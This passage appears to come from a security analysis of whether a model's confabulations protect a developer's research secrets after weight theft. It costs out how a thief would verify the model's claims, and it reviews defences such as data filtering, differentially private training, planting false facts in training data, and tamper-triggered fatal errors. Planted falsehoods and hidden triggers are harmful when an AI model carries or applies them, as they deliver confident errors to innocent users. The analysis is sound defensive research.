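With the smaller noise figure from the post-training experiments, detecting a one-point gain takes six runs with a change and six without. The 38 surviving claims can share one set of baseline runs, so testing them all takes 234 runs, or $234,000 at an assumed $1,000 a run. The tests would confirm about 19 of the 24 genuine claims and, if the inventions have no effect, fewer than one of the 14 invented ones. A ten-part recipe built from confirmed claims would have about an 83% chance of containing no inventions.

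Only $84,000 of that bill is spent on invented claims. With the larger noise figure, each claim needs 64 runs and the total rises to $2.5 million, which anyone able to train a large model could still afford.

Claims that need a run near full size are far more expensive to test. Suppose four of the 38 claims need such runs, and the thief tests each with three runs, plus three shared baseline runs, at DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million per run. The 15 runs cost $84 million, of which about $25 million is spent testing invented claims. A thief would probably drop such claims or accept them untested. Confabulation therefore protects a developer's knowledge of what happens at large scale much better than it protects an optimiser setting.

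How much the stolen model helps also depends on what the thief would do without it. Suppose they would test 100 ideas from a public model, of which ten work. That would take 606 runs and confirm eight ideas, or about 76 runs per confirmed idea. Testing the stolen model's claims takes about 12 runs per confirmed detail. Under these assumptions, a model that invents 70% of its claims still cuts the number of runs needed to find an improvement to about a sixth.

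### How the base rate changes the sum

The next table keeps the accuracy of the checks fixed and changes only the number of genuine claims.

| Genuine claims in 100 | Claims that pass sampling | Precision, sampling only | Precision with an unrelated probe | Precision with a related probe | Test runs per confirmed claim, sampling only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 22 | 11% | 33% | 14% | 71 |
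| 10 | 26 | 31% | 64% | 37% | 25 |
| 30 | 38 | 63% | 87% | 70% | 12 |
| 60 | 56 | 86% | 96% | 89% | 9 |

At a base rate of 3%, a confirmed claim costs almost as much as an idea from a public model, so the thief gains very little from the theft that they can test. At 60%, confabulation adds hardly any cost. Claims about settled design choices might fall near the bottom of the table, and claims about details logged once might fall near the top.

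A thief doesn't know the base rate at first but can learn it by testing 20 of the claims that survive sampling, which takes 126 runs. About ten will pass if the base rate is 30%, and about two if it is 3%. The thief can then decide whether the remaining claims are worth testing.

### Why a second check may add little

The difference between 87% and 70% in the example depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) offers a way to describe this for groups of language models. It gives each model j a hidden score on each question:

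Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j

U is a factor all the models share, such as how misleading the question is, and ξ_j is noise that affects only model j. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Model j makes an error when Z_j falls below a threshold. If ρ is 0, the models' errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, models with the same threshold make errors on exactly the same questions.

The formula can describe the sampling check and the probe if Z_j falls below the threshold when check j accepts an invention. In the example, the threshold is set so that each check accepts 20% of inventions.

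| ρ | Share of inventions accepted by sampling that the probe also accepts | Precision after both checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 70% |

Studies of different models answering the same questions suggest that strong correlation is common:

- **Estimates of quantities.** *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models' rough numerical estimates. After limiting the influence of extreme values, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. One model's repeated answers varied independently around its typical answer, but the typical answer was often wrong in the same direction as other models' answers.
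- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- **Legal questions.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

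*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Using different models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites a study in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

These correlations describe models' answers, not checks on one model's claims, so the table can't use them as values of ρ. They also conflict with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between the consistent errors of a Llama and a Qwen model. That study used open questions, which have many more possible wrong answers than multiple-choice questions.

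Sampling, token probabilities and probes all draw on the same weights, so the checks in the theft case have more in common than two models do. Orgad and colleagues' probes were least reliable on wrong answers that a model kept repeating, and sampling misses those answers too. The 60% in the example is a guess, but it is probably closer to the truth than 20%.

An experiment is a better second check. An unlucky random seed can make its result wrong, but the seed is unrelated to the model's confidence.

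### What makes the claims cheaper to use

Some invented claims improve the thief's model anyway. If a fifth of the 14 that survive sampling do, about 27 of the 38 claims are useful, and the useful share rises from 63% to 71%. These inventions would pass the tests along with the genuine claims.

A capable stolen model could also write and run the tests. This would save little money, because the low cost of Kirgis and colleagues' agents suggests that labour is already cheap compared with compute.

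Other stolen documents would probably help more. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems, describes several accusations against insiders, including one of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. Someone who can steal weights may well have other files too. Suppose those files settle 40 of the 100 claims, including 12 of the 30 genuine ones. The thief accepts those 12 and applies the sampling check to the other 60 claims, which raises overall precision from 63% to 76%.

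The thief could also use the files to estimate how often the sampling check is right about this developer's records, which can't be estimated from public facts. The estimate would probably be too high, because details in stolen files are more likely to have appeared in several documents, which makes the model more likely to have memorised them.

The thief can also keep the weights until detection methods improve or the developer publishes something that confirms a few of the model's claims. But the secrets lose value in the meantime as other developers find the same techniques.

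### Keeping details out of the weights

A developer can lower the base rate of genuine claims by leaving its records out of the training data. If this cut the rate from 30% to 10%, precision after sampling would fall from 63% to 31%, and the cost of each confirmed claim would double. Most of the remaining genuine claims would be ones the model had worked out or guessed.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this kind of filtering on hazardous biology. Filtering in several stages preserved most of the models' general knowledge but removed the biology slightly less thoroughly. Research records are probably easier to exclude because a developer knows where it stores them, although public papers and staff conversations can contain the same ideas.

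An assistant that never trained on the developer's research records can't answer staff questions about them from memory, so the developer has to build a search system that finds the relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. This improves accuracy, since the model can copy a learning rate from a log instead of recalling it. But the developer then has to guard a database of those records, and a thief who copies both the database and the weights gets the true details with no confabulation.

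### Training that limits memorisation

Another option is to train on the records but limit how much the model can retain of any one secret. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for companies to do this when training on their own data. The method builds on differential privacy, which adds random noise to each training step so that no single example has much effect on the result. Standard differential privacy also hides whether an example was in the data, and it usually protects everything equally. But a company may not mind outsiders knowing that a secret project exists, and it may care far more about some files than others.

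The definition sets a cap, r, for each secret. Someone who could guess the secret with probability at most p before seeing the model must not be able to identify it with probability above r afterwards. The method first limits how often each secret appears by giving every training example a weight that sets its chance of selection, then adds enough noise to meet all the caps.

They tested it by fine-tuning a very small model, BERT-Tiny, on paper abstracts, with 100,000 fairly rare words standing in for secrets. Limiting how often each secret appeared cut the noise required about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with adding noise while training on all the data. The comparison doesn't show how much worse the protected model was than one trained without protection. Their accounting also assumed a dataset and batch ten times larger than the ones they used.

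The protection depends on how easy the secret was to guess. In the experiment, p was one in ten billion and the highest r was one in 1,000. Their formula gives the cap that the same limit on leakage would produce for other secrets:

| Secret | Chance of guessing it without the model | Highest chance with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word with a one-in-ten-billion prior, as in the experiment | 0.00000001% | 0.1% |
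| A four-digit test score, all values equally likely | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| A peak learning rate that 40% of runs use | 40% | 49% |

The method could therefore keep a thief from getting exact scores, but not from getting good guesses about conventional settings. That seems like the right tradeoff for a developer, since the thief could get those guesses from any strong model.

Finding the secrets is harder than protecting them. Ganesh and colleagues call this an important open problem, because somebody has to mark every example that contains each secret. Test scores in a log are easy to mark, but a training trick that forty people have discussed in their own words is harder, and the cap doesn't protect discussions left unmarked. The trick is also probably worth more to the thief than the score.

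The method would make the assistant less useful to staff on the same details it protects from a thief. If the model can't retain a run's learning rate, staff can't get it from the model either.

### Planting false details

A developer could also add false details to the training data, so that a thief collects some of them along with the true ones. A planted falsehood differs from a confabulation because the model learned it. Repeated sampling, high token probabilities and probes are meant to pick out what a model has learned, so a planted learning rate may pass these tests as easily as a real one.

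Suppose 20 of the 100 claims in the example are planted, 30 are genuine and 50 are invented. If the sampling check accepts planted claims as often as genuine ones, it keeps 24 genuine, 16 planted and 10 invented claims, and precision is 48%. Adding an unrelated probe raises precision only to 56%. More checks of the same kind could not raise it above 60%, because they would remove the invented claims but keep planted claims as often as genuine ones.

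*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly models hold false facts that researchers have trained into them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each fact, written as if the fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. The model applied most of them in related tasks and usually kept to them when told it had just been trained on something false, or when a second model argued against them over four turns. Letting a reasoning model think longer made little difference.

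Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classed the planted facts as true. A stricter test on a smaller model used probes trained on a mixture that included other planted facts, labelled true or false. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A false learning rate for a private run resembles these plausible falsehoods, since nothing in public text contradicts it. The developer's own records might contradict it, though, if they were also in the training data.

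Planting at that scale takes many documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each fact that it trained into a model, so 20 planted details would need between 200,000 and 800,000 documents. In the example, the planted claims would add 12 survivors and 72 test runs, which would cost the thief $72,000. It would be better to use the documents for claims that the thief can test only at full size.

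### Falsehoods that appear only after tampering

The most detailed measurements of planted falsehoods come from work on a different problem, the removal of a model's refusals. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally until someone altered their weights to stop them refusing dangerous requests, and then to answer fluently but with a critical error. For seven of the eight models he tested on hazardous chemical and biological requests, an automated judge found a fatal error in 51% to 90% of the tampered model's answers. An expert's review suggests that the training raised the error rate by about half as much as the judge had measured.

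He also tested sampling 64 answers and taking the most common value for each detail. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave a fully correct answer on 8.3% of 24 requests. With a 27-billion-parameter one, it did so on 62.5%, so the defence had largely failed against this check. The results differ partly because the true value outvotes scattered errors, but the smaller model often repeated the same error.

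On a larger set of 74 requests, the smaller model's samples agreed strongly enough for 15 combined answers to be accepted. Ten of these contained a false detail, so precision was 33%, compared with 98% for the same model without the defence. This is the only measurement among these studies of how planted errors affect a consistency check.

Asking the smaller model to audit its own answers did not help, because it flagged correct and false values alike. A probe trained on labelled examples separated flawed from sound answers with an AUROC of 0.97, partly because the defence had made flawed answers easier to detect. But strict filtering with the probe left only 12.5% of the answers. Filtering also cannot recover a true value that the model never produces, and in 64 samples the model never gave the correct value for 20 of 100 details.

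Outside information weakened the defence. When Russinovich fine-tuned the tampered model on another model's unchecked answers, the share of its answers with a fatal error fell from 83% to 30%. A thief who wants private research details would have to steal that outside information too.

The trigger would also work poorly for research records. An internal assistant is supposed to answer staff questions about training runs, so a thief would have no refusal to remove, and the false answers would not appear. Russinovich found that the false answers also did not appear when a prompt alone got past the refusals.

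### False entries in a database

A developer that keeps its records outside the weights can plant errors in them without misleading its own staff. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, built AURA, a system for knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts that a language model can consult). AURA adds plausible false entries, each with an encrypted tag. Authorised users hold a key that removes the false entries before the model sees them.

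Without the key, a system using the stolen graph correctly answered about 5% of the questions it had got right with the clean version. With the key, every answer matched the original, and responses took at most 14% longer. Wang and colleagues also tried cleaning the graph with a tool trained on the original data, which a thief wouldn't have. It removed about a fifth of the false entries and raised the thief's accuracy to 17.7%. Their test questions covered public facts, so the defence might work better for private facts, which the model can't answer from its own knowledge.

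They argue that a thief with enough experts to check the graph could build one without stealing it. That argument is weaker for training recipes, because checking a good setting usually takes less work than finding one. The approach also can't be applied to a model's weights, because training blends true and false entries and leaves no tags to remove. It also fails if the thief steals the key.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a related trap for people who copy a model by sending it many questions. The trap wastes their limited queries by steering them towards true but useless facts. A thief who has the weights can ask as many questions as they like, so the trap would do little to hinder them.

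### What planted errors cost the developer's staff

An assistant trained on planted falsehoods gives them to the developer's own staff as well as to a thief. Staff can check its answers against the records, but if they have to check every one, its memory of run details is useless to them, and the developer might as well have left those details out. Correcting the errors in the prompt might not work reliably. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that models abandoned false facts supplied in the prompt more easily under repeated challenge than those trained into them. If true corrections behave the same way, an employee who kept questioning a corrected answer could cause the assistant to return to the planted value.

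Errors can also spread. An employee might waste a large training run on a false setting, or copy it into a design document that might then go into the next model's training data. The developer would need a closely guarded list of all the planted details, and a thief who got the list would know exactly what to discard.

Planting details about training runs that never took place might avoid much of this. Staff would rarely ask about the invented runs because they know which ones are real, but a thief would not know which names to ignore. No published study has tested this approach, and a thief with the developer's list of runs could quickly identify the invented ones.

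Russinovich's approach spares most users, because the false answers are meant to appear only after tampering. But even without tampering, one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, gave wrong values in harmless laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often. People who innocently download a tampered copy would receive confident falsehoods, and so could people who had no part in a theft but get the stolen model, or a product built on it, from the thief.

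### Can a developer count confabulation as protection?

The case for doing so is that confabulation leaves the thief unsure what is genuine when checking is most expensive. In the example, a ten-part recipe that has passed one check is almost never wholly genuine, and the claims about large runs would cost tens of millions of dollars to verify. Even a delay is useful, because other developers may publish or rediscover a technique before the thief has confirmed it. A thief may also suspect planted errors when there are none, and pay for extra tests.

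Confabulation probably adds little to a thief's costs. Small runs can test most of the claims in the example, and they cost very little compared with the billions of dollars that a leading developer spends on research compute. The thief can also profit from a few confirmed settings without having the whole recipe. Confabulation gives the least protection to design choices that many documents repeat, which include some of a developer's most valuable knowledge.

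The developer also wants the model to recall its researchers' work, because that makes it a more useful assistant to them, but more accurate recall raises the thief's base rate of genuine recipes. Better detection methods would raise the thief's precision, and the developer can't make a stolen copy more secure.

A developer should therefore assume that confabulation will delay a thief by an unknown amount, and should not use it as a reason to relax the protection of its weights or the rules on its training data. RAND's advice to keep models trained on sensitive insights within the same security boundary still applies, as does Banerjee's warning that such models are an exception to the rule that stolen weights reveal little. The developer should base any allowance for confabulation on measurements of its own model, since the example's result changes eightfold depending on the base rate, which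 an outsider can't find out.

### Measuring leakage with the answer key

A developer has the records, so it can replace the invented numbers in the example with real ones. It could draw a random sample of details from the archive, group them by how many documents mention each, then ask the model about them and compare its answers with the records. Separate results for settled design choices, details copied into several reports and details logged once would be more useful than an average, because a good score on the first group can hide a poor one on the last.

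To separate leaks from good guesses, the developer should ask a control model the same questions, ideally one trained without a random part of the records. If the assistant gets 30 of 100 details right and the control gets 12, training on private records accounts for about 18 of the correct details.

Researchers can next test the checks a thief could use, which include repeated sampling, token probabilities and a probe trained only on public facts, and measure the hit rate and false acceptance rate of each. Counting the invented details that pass two checks at once would settle whether 20% or 60% is the better figure. The results should include how many genuine details a thief could identify beyond what the control model guesses, and roughly how many test runs each would take.

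Some details need a more sensitive test. Planted random codes, like those Schwarzschild and colleagues used, can reveal a trace of memory that never appears in the model's answers. Ganesh and colleagues gave models the opening of a training passage and checked whether they could continue it exactly. Adding a little noise in training made exact continuations much rarer, but some remained even at high noise, because models can continue a sequence such as "12345" without having memorised it. A control model would show which continuations don't depend on memorisation. The continuation test overstates what a thief without the opening text could do, and it misses ideas that the model can explain in other words.

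If a model gives no correct answers to 300 questions about details logged once, the true rate of correct answers could still be as high as 1% (95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 leaks in an archive with 300,000 such details. The model might also hold facts that it gives only when it reasons first or when the question takes a different form, so the developer should vary the questions. The developer should also repeat the test on fine-tuned copies, since a thief can fine-tune the model too.

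The test requires a file that pairs questions about the developer's most sensitive runs with the correct answers. A thief who got this file could use it to check what the model says, so the developer has to store it apart from the weights and keep both the file and the test logs out of every later training set.
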